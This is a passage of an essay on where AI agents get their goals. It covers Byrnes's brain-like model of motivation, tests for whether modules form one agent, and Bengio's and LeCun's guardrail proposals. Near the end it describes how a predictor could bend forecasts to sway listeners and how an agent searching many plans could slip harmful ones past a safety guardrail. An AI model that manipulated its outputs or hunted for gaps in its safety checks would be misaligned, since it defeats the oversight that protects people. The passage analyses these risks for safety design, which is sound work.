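Byrnes's main example is how he came to want prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. Before he tried it, his world model contained concepts such as cakes, shops and himself. When he took his first bite, the taste system in the brainstem detected the sugar, and the steering subsystem sent signals for sweetness and positive valence. The assessors had not predicted such strong signals, so they adjusted. Since he was thinking about eating prinsesstårta then, the adjustment linked this thought to the reward.

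The adjustment resembles the critic's training in the kitchen robot. If v is the valence that the assessor predicted, V is the valence that the steering subsystem then sent and α is the learning rate, the new prediction is

v + α(V − v).

If the prediction is 1, the actual valence is 9 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new prediction is 1 + 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 5.

Now suppose that, long afterwards, it occurs to him to order the cake for the following weekend. The decision has five steps:

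1. The thought generator produces the thought "I'll order a prinsesstårta for Saturday".
2. The assessors respond with a scorecard, which might contain a high value for sweetness, a low one for pain and a valence of 5.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about the body, such as hunger or nausea, and sets the actual valence.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger, starts to control his movements and leads to further thoughts, such as where to find the bakery's number. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.
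5. The assessors compare their predictions with the signals that follow and adjust.

In the third step, the steering subsystem often has no evidence of its own and adopts the assessor's estimate of 5. If the person is nauseous, it can override that estimate. Byrnes suspects that the brain often does something in between, such as taking a weighted average. Suppose the steering subsystem calculates −10 for a nauseous person and the assessor's estimate gets 60 per cent of the weight. The result is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1, so the person drops the plan. This matches the common experience that even the idea of cake can be unpleasant during nausea.

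The valence applies to the whole thought. The thought of calling a stranger might have a valence of −2 on its own, but "I'm calling the bakery to get my cake" might have a valence of 3, so the person makes the call. Byrnes thinks people mostly compare such thoughts one after another, because two complex thoughts would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. For example, someone who plans to go to the gym may think of going to a café instead, then return to the thought of the gym if the café seems worse.

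Byrnes also has to explain why people keep going before the reward arrives. His example is feeling cold and walking upstairs for 30 seconds to fetch a sweater. The brainstem receives no evidence of warmth on the way, but the idea of putting on the sweater stays in mind, and the assessor keeps giving it a positive valence. When the sweater proves warm, the assessor can link the reward directly to the idea without first learning the value of every step on the stairs.

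In standard reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain estimates something closer to the next valence that the steering subsystem will set on its own evidence, however long that takes. If a stubbed toe brings a reward of −1 per second, the sum is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds. An estimate of the next valence is about −1 in both cases. Byrnes says he doesn't remember the longer pain as twice as bad, though he doesn't think the choice between the two matters much to the overall model.

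It is less clear why, under this model, a person would take steps towards getting the cake rather than daydream about it. Vividly imagining a slice may activate the concept of eating prinsesstårta more strongly than looking for a cash machine does, although only the search helps the person get the cake. Byrnes suggests that the reward signal roughly follows changes in the expected probability of getting the cake. This would favour looking for the cash machine, but people do both, so the brain may not cleanly separate daydreaming about a goal from working towards it.

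*social agency* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the example may not show planning at all, because Byrnes had probably learned from other people to associate thoughts of food with ordering it well in advance. Its author also enjoys cake but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead. This is a reasonable explanation of where the idea came from, and the model doesn't require people to invent their plans. But it doesn't explain why Byrnes acted on the idea. A better test would be a situation with no familiar routine, such as finding that the only bakery has closed, where a world model should help more than a learned association.

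### How someone comes to want to be out of debt

An innate drive is a built-in source of reward or punishment, such as hunger, pain or curiosity. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, is something a person can think about and plan for. In Byrnes's model, the learning subsystem contains the concepts that make up the goal, and the person's motivation to pursue it comes originally from the steering subsystem.

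The steering subsystem can make a person want to get out of debt even though it has no concept of debt. A child's cortex can learn what debt is from parents and school without the concept acquiring much valence. Suppose the child later borrows money, cannot repay it and has a humiliating argument with the lender. The steering subsystem reacts to cues such as an angry face and a raised voice by sending signals for stress and negative valence. Since the person is thinking about the debt at the time, the assessors begin to predict those signals whenever the debt comes to mind. They predict relief when the person thinks of being free of it, so a plan to work extra shifts can have a positive valence even though the shifts are tiring.

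Because learning depends on what the person is thinking about, it can attach valence to the wrong thing. Someone who wins a prize may credit hard work or a pair of lucky underpants. If someone is punched in the back while thinking about a television programme, the brain has to turn its attention to the attack before the assessors adjust, or they will learn to predict back pain from thoughts of the programme.

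The adjustments also depend more on experience than on information. Byrnes knows that cocaine would produce intense feelings, but he has never tried it and is mostly indifferent to the idea of taking it. People become addicted by using the drug, not by reading about it. He concludes that a brain-like agent would choose plans by the current settings of its assessors, even if it could predict that another plan would bring more reward. If he is right, someone who has never owed money would learn to fear debt mainly through its links to other unpleasant things, such as other people's disapproval.

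Social goals pose the same problem. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who discusses the model in an essay for Asterisk, gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though no innate circuit can represent an important scientist. He also describes Byrnes's account of laughter, in which an innate circuit triggers laughter at mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation. Tickling can activate this circuit in a baby. As the child grows up, an assessor could learn to predict the same reaction in more abstract situations, so that a joke about an awkward dinner has a similar effect.

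### Three classes of drives

Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a steering subsystem by whether an AI would need them. The first class consists of drives that general intelligence may require. Curiosity is his main candidate, since a system that begins with random outputs has to explore before it knows what exploration is good for. Later it might seek information simply because this helps with other goals. A machine with only curiosity could spend its time finding patterns in clouds, so he also suggests a drive to pay attention to people and language.

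The second class covers the other human drives, including hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require normal social instincts, because some people with very unusual ones, such as high-functioning sociopaths, can still understand the world and carry out elaborate plans. Developers who want a machine to have human social instincts would therefore have to figure out how those instincts work and build them in.

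The third class contains any other drive that a developer adds, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance or for inventing a better solar cell. The human brainstem has nothing like these drives, but a programmer can put them in the reward function just as easily. The learning subsystem would then acquire knowledge, habits and explicit goals that serve them, so two machines with the same learning algorithms but different drives could become very different agents.

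Curiosity is hard to place in one subsystem, because the surprise that seems to drive it depends on the cortex's predictions. When a reader asked whether the drive might therefore come from the cortex, Byrnes replied that the cortex certainly sends signals that affect reward, and that crediting one side of a connection from the cortex to the brainstem is a little arbitrary. He also distinguished learning to predict from wanting to predict. The cortex adjusts its connections to reduce its prediction errors, but an animal motivated only to reduce them could spend all day in a dark room, where little would surprise it.

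### An agent whose reward is always zero

Byrnes uses a thought experiment about MuZero to support his claim that all motivation starts in the steering subsystem. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games. It learns a model of the game, estimates how much reward each position will lead to, and searches for good moves. He argues that if the reward were always zero, MuZero would go on producing random outputs forever and would never develop a goal such as fighting for justice.

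A short calculation shows why. The value of an action a is the immediate reward r plus the estimated value V of the next state s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ that gives less weight to later rewards:

Q(a) = r + γV(s′).

If r is always zero, training moves V towards zero too, so every action ends up with a value of zero and the search has no basis for choosing one move over another. The program might keep some accidental preference from its starting weights, but nothing in its training would turn that preference into an aim.

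The argument works for systems that get their preferences from reward. A language model trained only to predict text can write a passionate case for justice without any reward, because it imitates people who care about justice. Byrnes accepts this and treats brain-like systems as a different class of algorithm. To apply the argument to people, he therefore needs the added premise that the cortex learns from scratch and gets its motivation from reward. He adds that a cortex trained only to predict its inputs would know how things are but have no view of how they should be. He also points to groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting.

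Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist who divides the brain in a similar way, reached a more reassuring conclusion about AI. He argued that a machine modelled on the cortex wouldn't have the drives that come from older parts of the brain. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex, because a useful machine also needs something to steer it.

Byrnes also objects to treating the two subsystems as rival agents. The steering subsystem has no plans for the future, and the learning subsystem can't pursue a thought without a favourable valence. In Byrnes's model, a hunger striker's hunger and desire for freedom both come from innate drives, although the striker may feel that hunger is an outside force and the desire for freedom is the true self. The striker's decision depends on the valence the brain gives to each plan.

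### Marblestone's many cost functions

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, had already proposed that evolution gave the brain many cost functions, that different areas learn to minimise different ones, and that these functions change as the animal develops. One area might learn to make movements more accurate, while another learns to reduce surprise at what the eyes see. They also proposed that the learning takes place in structures specialised for tasks such as storing memories and routing information.

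They doubted that a general learning algorithm would learn exactly what an animal needs in the right order. A sequence of training objectives could guide it. For example, a brain area that will recognise faces might first learn from a crude rule that looks for two dots above a line. Once it can find faces, signals linked to social rewards could train it to distinguish expressions. Similarly, a duckling first forms a template of its parent, then uses it to set targets for learning other skills, such as foraging.

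An animal can have many cost functions without having many goals, because most of these costs determine what a brain area learns rather than what the animal does. The same is true of the separate training targets in LeCun's design. Conflicts arise only when several objectives influence the same action.

In a talk reported in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav argued that a brain can't run fundamentally separate objectives in parallel without something to arbitrate between them, unless it meets very demanding conditions. He also said that researchers have no account of where goals come from and have been able to ignore the question because experimenters choose the goals in laboratory tasks. Outside the laboratory, someone giving a talk may be trying to finish on time, make eye contact and avoid saying anything stupid, while also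 getting hungry.

Byrnes's answer to both problems is valence, a single number that the steering subsystem computes from the different predictions, perhaps by a rule as simple as a weighted average. This number determines whether the thought stays in mind, so no miniature person inside the head has to compare the goals. An innate rule can weigh eye contact against punctuality only if the assessors have learned enough about each, and Byrnes has not worked out the rule in detail.

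In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone largely adopts Byrnes's division of the brain. He argues that AI researchers have made great progress with network architectures and learning rules but have paid much less attention to the signals that determine what a network learns. The main change from the 2016 paper is the source of those signals. Marblestone and colleagues allowed one area of the cortex to generate cost functions for another, while Byrnes traces all motivation back to the steering subsystem. Marblestone finds support for Byrnes's theory in studies of mice, songbirds and fruit flies, but says its details are far from validated. He thinks testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects.

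### Who rejects learning from scratch

Many evolutionary psychologists would disagree with Byrnes about the cortex. Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, for example, hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Others compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model and think the cortex can already do useful things when an individual begins to learn. But in his post on learning from scratch, Byrnes lists Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who would probably agree with most of it. He finds it hard to tell how controversial the hypothesis is, because few neuroscientists ask the question in this form.

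In reply to the post, a reader with a background in neuroscience raised the more practical objection that an animal has a lot to learn in little time, so any head start from evolution might be essential. The reader added that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without the waves of activity that pass through the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially, which suggests that some of the learning happens before the animal sees anything.

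To explain the head start, Byrnes pointed to convolutional networks, a type of artificial network for images. Their structure biases them towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, which speeds up learning, but their weights start out random. An innate bias is therefore compatible with learning from scratch. But the more innate structure and prenatal learning the hypothesis allows, the harder it is to refute by studying newborns.

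The dispute matters more for his account of motivation than for the idea of a single agent. If the cortex contains innate modules, some human motives could come from them rather than from the steering subsystem. The brain could still act as a single agent if it used a common valence to choose between the modules' plans.

### Where goals come from in the two designs

Marblestone notes that Byrnes's picture of the brain overlaps substantially with LeCun's proposal. Most functions in one have a rough counterpart in the other.

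| Function | LeCun's design | Byrnes's model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes plans and predicts their results | Actor and world model | Thought generator |
| Fixed evaluation | Intrinsic cost | Steering subsystem |
| Learned evaluation | Critic | Thought assessors |
| Changes the balance between drives | Configurator | Innate rules that respond to hunger, nausea and other bodily states |
| Source of explicit goals | Tasks and subgoals from the configurator | Learned concepts that have acquired valence |

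The largest difference is in the last row. LeCun's configurator starts from a task, whereas Byrnes's model has no module that receives one. A goal forms when experience attaches valence to a concept. Subgoals form in the same way; for example, the thought of phoning the bakery acquires valence from the cake. The model therefore doesn't need a configurator that can already choose subgoals, but the designer has less control over which goals develop.

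LeCun's critic could produce some of the same effects, but the designer's intrinsic cost also contributes directly to the evaluation of every plan. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can evaluate a plan about debt or dinner parties only through the assessors' predictions. A robot built to LeCun's design would plan a dinner party because someone had given it the task, whereas one built to Byrnes's model might propose a party without being asked if earlier parties had led to praise and its developers had made praise rewarding.

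## When a set of modules is one agent

In LeCun's design and in Byrnes's model, a single evaluation determines which plan goes ahead, so it is easy to see the whole as one agent. Other systems are harder to classify because their parts may have separate loss functions, vote on what to do, or only make predictions. Several researchers have proposed tests based on how a system's behaviour depends on the consequences of its actions, rather than on its number of modules.

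### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

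Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses left or right, moves that way with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. Suppose the experimenters instead put the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to find out. If it switches to choosing left, it passes the test.

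Further interventions can show what the mouse wants. The experimenters can stop its position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. The experimenters can also stop the mouse's choice from having any effect. A mouse that chooses for the sake of results will then stop adapting, whereas a barometer would keep responding to the weather even if its reading affected nothing.

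The result can depend on whether the test includes the process that created the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone fails the test, but the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't once its weights stop changing.

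This matters for the kitchen robot, which can act from habit or by planning. If the floor becomes slippery, a robot acting from a frozen habit will cross it at the usual speed. If the robot plans with a world model that is still learning, it will predict falls after a few slips and choose another route. So the planner passes the test by itself, but the habit passes only together with the training that produced it.

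### Two losses, one agent

Actor-critic systems, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor follows its estimates, look like a counterexample to the idea that an agent needs one objective. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor chooses an action A and the critic supplies an estimate Q(A) of the reward. The actor's utility is the estimate, Y = Q(A). If R is the actual reward, the critic's utility is

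W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the estimate is correct. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective.

Suppose a robot can hold a glass tightly, for a reward of 6, or loosely, for a reward of 2. The critic initially estimates 3 for the tight grip and 5 for the loose one, so the actor chooses the loose grip. The reward is 2, so the critic's utility is −(2 − 5)² = −9, and training lowers its estimate for the loose grip to 2. The actor then chooses the tight grip and receives 6, and training raises that estimate to 6. From then on the robot uses the grip with the higher reward, although the actor only follows the estimates and the critic only corrects them.

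Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here because the actor and the critic each adapt to serve a different utility. If the glass becomes slippery, the critic's estimates change, and the actor's choice changes only because the estimates did. But if the model leaves out the critic and includes only the action, the resulting state and the reward, the method identifies one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate at different levels of detail.

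The choice of description can affect a safety analysis. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that in one reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system, the critic is the only agent. An analyst who used this diagram would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although in practice it is trying to influence both.

Kenton and colleagues did not prove that the simpler description was valid. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond proved it for the one-step case in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026). They require the simple model, which has one agent, to predict the same behaviour as the detailed model with two parts, both in ordinary conditions and under interventions such as changing how actions lead to rewards. They show that the actor-critic system meets this condition, and that the single agent in the simple model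 maximises the reward. The result assumes that each part does its job optimally. A real critic makes mistakes, and the whole system will then follow the critic's mistaken estimates until training corrects them.

The method can also merge separate agents into one. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a game in which a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, but only the human knows what the human prefers. The method assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. A shared objective is enough for the method to treat several decision-makers as one agent, which makes sense for the modules of a robot but not for a robot and its owner.

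Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if every part follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the system, the combination can be an agent only in a trivial sense. The proof assumes some conditions on how the simple model summarises the detailed one. But a program with fixed rules can still choose well if it receives a description of the consequences as an input. The result therefore depends on whether the modeller treats a change in the consequences as a new input or as a change in how the world works. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) criticises the original test for the same dependence on modelling choices. The test detects an agent in one model of a cheese-seeking mouse and none in another, although the two models describe essentially the same situation.

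### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a scale. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer gives cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1, and predicts that the mouse will move towards the cheese with probability

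e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Here β stands for how reliably the mouse picks the better option. A β of zero describes a mouse that moves at random, and β = ln 2 gives the 80 per cent in the example. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

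A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the utility of cheese. The maximum rises with the number of choices, reaching 6.9 for ten such choices, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

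Researchers can also use the measure to find the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more routes now led to success and reaching the goal was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one explained its route better.

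Researchers could use this measure on a modular system by scoring the actor against the critic's estimates and the whole system against the reward. They would have to choose the variables carefully, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a chatbot is towards the text it writes would therefore tell them little. The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. For example, a robot that goes to the kitchen because its owner is there will seem to have the goal of being in the kitchen unless researchers also test it with the owner elsewhere.

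Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as a search for the black hole. They also ask how an observer could tell a mouse that wants this cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that is just hungry. The calculation quickly becomes intractable when two mice respond to each other. They describe a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues, who estimate what a system is capable of and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done with those capabilities.

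Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on the observer's model. This is less of a problem for deciding whether modules form one agent, because an observer can compare two explanations of the same behaviour. If the observer can predict what a robot will do as well from a single objective as from a separate objective for each module, and still can after someone changes the consequences of the robot's actions, that is a good reason to treat the robot as one agent. The comparison still can't rule out an objective that nobody thought to include.

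### Modular and bounded are different properties

None of these tests measures whether a system is bounded. A robot with only one table to clear would still choose another route if the floor were wet, so it is an agent with a bounded task. Drexler's conditions for a service imply that having modules doesn't determine whether a system is bounded either. Modular and non-modular systems can each be bounded or unbounded.

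| | Bounded | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Several modules | A translation pipeline that splits a text into sentences, translates them, checks the grammar and stops | A planner with a world model, a critic and an actor, whose cost counts all future untidiness |
| One undivided network | An image classifier that returns one label for each picture | A policy trained end to end, from camera to motors, on a reward that has no end date |

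Changing only the planner's cost module could move it to the bounded column. An engineer can also remove the modules and keep the objective by training a single network to copy the planner's choices. The copy will keep tidying for as long as the original would have.

A diagram of an architecture doesn't settle whether its modules form one agent. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) defines an architecture by its modules, how they connect and what kinds of knowledge they can hold. This definition doesn't specify the models or algorithms inside the modules, so two agents with the same wiring can work very differently. The paper compares this to a car assembly line, where the wheels always go on after the axle but either a worker or a robot may tighten the bolts.

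A short trial may not reveal the bounds of a system's task. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later result only through some earlier state, it must look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later result. A robot that aims for a clean kitchen next month will therefore also seem to aim for whatever state of the kitchen tomorrow leads to it. This makes goal-directedness easier to detect, but robots with one-day and endless tasks may behave identically on the first day.

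### Votes, vetoes and sums

The classic account of a mind without a central self is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky described the mind as a society of simple processes, none of which has a mind of its own. He called them agents, though most are closer to what engineers call modules. In a child playing with blocks, one process builds a tower and another is ready to knock it down. Both belong to a larger process for play, which competes with those for eating and sleeping. Minsky suggested that if the conflict over the tower goes on too long, the play process weakens and the child goes off to eat, without a central self making the decision.

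Some ways of settling conflicts between modules produce behaviour that doesn't fit a single objective, although Minsky's society can produce a child who acts sensibly. Suppose the kitchen robot can vacuum, dust or recharge, and three modules each assign a penalty to every plan.

| Plan | Tidiness cost | Noise cost | Battery cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Dust | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
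| Recharge | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The tidiness module ranks the plans, from best to worst, vacuum, dust, recharge. The noise module ranks them dust, recharge, vacuum, and the battery module ranks them recharge, vacuum, dust. If the robot decides by majority vote, vacuuming beats dusting, dusting beats recharging and recharging beats vacuuming, each by two votes to one. The winner depends on the order of the votes. If the robot first compares vacuuming with dusting and then compares the winner with recharging, it recharges. If it first compares dusting with recharging and then compares the winner with vacuuming, it vacuums.

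No single score can describe these choices, because vacuuming would have to score higher than dusting, dusting higher than recharging, and recharging higher than vacuuming. A robot whose modules could vote again at any time might also keep switching between jobs and drain its battery on the way. Economists and AI researchers point to this kind of waste when they argue that a consistent agent must have a utility function, which ranks every outcome by a single number.

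Giving every module a veto over changes of plan avoids the cycle. The robot will finish whatever it started, because at least one module objects to every switch. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that such behaviour can be consistent even though no utility function describes it. His example is a committee that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or pepperoni, because one member would veto each swap. The committee would refuse even a free swap, so it isn't indifferent between the two, but it never pays for a series of swaps that leaves it with the pizza it started with. Wentworth showed that a committee with vetoes can represent any set of preferences that contains no cycles, and suggested that people often behave more like such a committee than like a single utility maximiser.

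Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author argue that members with vetoes would often gain by making a deal. They imagine two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David would both rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But if they can only swap mushroom for anchovy and later anchovy for pepperoni, John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. Suppose they agree that, over many evenings, John will allow the first swap ten times and David will allow the second ten times. They then eat ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom pizzas, and as many anchovy pizzas as before. John loses 10 units on the first set of swaps and gains 20 on the second. David gains 20 on the first and loses 10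 on the second, so each is 10 units better off.

Such deals are possible whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Once the members have made all of these deals, a utility function can describe the committee's choices. This informal argument assumes that the members keep their promises and agree about which offers are likely. A noise detector can't negotiate, but its designer or the training process could arrange the same trade in advance. Vetoes between modules may therefore be less stable than they look, particularly in a system under pressure to perform better.

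Adding up the costs avoids both problems. In the robot's table, recharging has the lowest total at 5, followed by dusting at 7 and vacuuming at 8. Because totals are numbers, ranking plans by them can't produce a cycle, and any two plans are either ranked or tied. The modules disagree as much as they did under majority voting, so the robot acts as one agent because of the rule for combining their costs. Unlike a vote, which needs only rankings, the sum requires costs on a common scale.

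Jørgensen and colleagues tested the effect of the decision rule in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen had a view on how much their country should pollute and disliked global pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results with a model that treated each country as one agent. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the pollution level with the highest total utility and charges voters for their effect on others. Under this rule, the model cut the prediction error by 95 per cent compared with assuming that nothing would change. When the median voter's choice won, it cut the error by 89 per cent. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error rose by 9 per cent. A random draw is hard to predict, which accounts for some of the gap. But the median result shows that a voting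 group can come close to acting as a single agent when the options lie on a line from less to more, unlike the robot's three chores.

A group can act as one agent without all its members benefiting. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) treat each part of a neural network as a set of probabilities over outcomes. They assume that a part favours the outcomes it considers likely, and measure an outcome's value to the part by the logarithm of the probability the part gives it. Combining the parts by a weighted sum of these values is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, each raised to the power of its part's weight, and rescaling the results to add up to one. They prove that combining parts this way can never benefit every part when there are two outcomes, but that it can when there are three or more.

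For example, suppose two parts both give recharging a probability of 0.9. The first gives vacuuming 0.07 and dusting 0.03, and the second reverses these. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are about 0.908 for recharging and 0.046 for each of the others. Each part's expected value rises slightly, from −0.386 to −0.381, because the combination strengthens the preference they share. If the system instead averages the probabilities, which is like letting a randomly chosen part decide, no arrangement can make some parts better off without making others worse off. Lee and colleagues also construct groups in which no weights would benefit every part.

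### Leaving out the goal

Lee and colleagues treat a prediction as a kind of preference. Some researchers hope to keep the two separate and build systems that understand the world without having preferences about it.

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argued that a machine modelled on the cortex would lack drives. He compared the cortex's model of the world to a map, which has no goals of its own, though people can use it to plan a trading route or an invasion. He accepted that useful machines would need goals, but thought these would not appear unless designers added them.

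In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues base a proposal on a similar idea. They want developers to focus on a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, including work on AI safety, and as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build anyway.

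Kenton and colleagues' interventions suggest how to check such a design. A weather forecast should change when the weather does, but not when the only change is in what people will do after hearing it. A system that altered its forecasts to influence its listeners would be choosing them for their effects. Training for accuracy doesn't automatically prevent this. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic example only makes predictions, but it counts as an agent because its accuracy depends on what it predicts. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money and so causes the failure, while a forecast that it will survive keeps it open. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Its designers could instead have it predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but they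 would then have fewer real outcomes to check it against.

A more practical objection is that a user can attach a planner to a system that only predicts. The user writes down a goal, has a simple program generate possible plans, and asks the predictor for the probability that each one will achieve the goal. The program then carries out the plan with the highest probability,

a* = argmax P(goal | a),

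and repeats the process when new data arrive. If the consequences of an action change and the predictor learns of it, the choice of plan changes too, so the combination passes the intervention test. The predictor's code is the same as before. LeCun's architecture has this form, and engineers have since added planners to trained predictors.

Defenders of non-agentic AI can reply that the goal now comes from a person. Today's training methods may produce an agent with goals that its developers didn't choose and can't easily see, whereas anyone with access to the planning program can read its goal. This would remove one important source of accidents. It would not stop a user with harmful aims, and a careless user could still write a goal that leads to harmful plans.

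Another answer is to control who may use the predictor and how. A company that runs it on its own computers could limit the number of questions, look for users who are comparing thousands of plans, and refuse to evaluate dangerous plans. These measures would stop working if someone stole or published the model's weights. Customers would also dislike them, since comparing plans is one of the most useful things a good predictor can do.

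Bengio and colleagues designed their guardrail on the assumption that agents will exist. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high. One module can therefore veto an agent's plans. Unlike John or David, the guardrail has no preferences, so the agent has nothing to offer it in a deal. But the agent could still find plans that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent's search turns up 10,000 harmful plans that would serve its goal, about ten will get through. The protection depends on how hard the agent searches as well as on the predictor's accuracy.

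## Whether a fixed cost module keeps the agent within bounds

Bengio hopes to make advanced AI safer by leaving goals out of it, while LeCun recommends building them in. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a reply to Bengio in which LeCun writes that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He thinks language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants machines that "by construction" can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety guardrails. A guardrail is a cost or condition that stops the machine from choosing harmful plans.

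### LeCun's case for guardrails

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, like LeCun a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun called this a simplified version of his own approach. LeCun listed submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simple, specific rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these guardrails to the instincts that evolution gave animals. Parental instincts make many animals care for their young, and as a side effect some also care for helpless animals of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat.

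Such guardrails fit naturally in the intrinsic cost, which LeCun wants to protect from both learning and outside modification. A robot could then revise its world model, critic and habits with experience, but learning could never remove the penalty for hurting someone.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to carry a knife past a child. Going now takes two minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of injuring the child, while waiting takes four minutes and carries no risk. If an injury costs 100, going now costs 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, so the robot goes. The designers would have to set the cost of an injury above 200 to make it wait. They could instead have the robot discard every plan that is too dangerous before it compares the rest:

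minimise C(plan), subject to P(injury | plan) ≤ ε,

where ε might be one in 10,000. No amount of saved time could then justify the risk. LeCun's 2022 design adds up costs, but his reply to Bengio insists that the system must obey its guardrails, which suggests a condition of this kind. His company describes its approach in similar terms. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* refers to systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

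Either kind of guardrail depends on the world model. If the real chance of an injury is one in 50 but the world model estimates it at one in 20,000, the plan passes. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun asked how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

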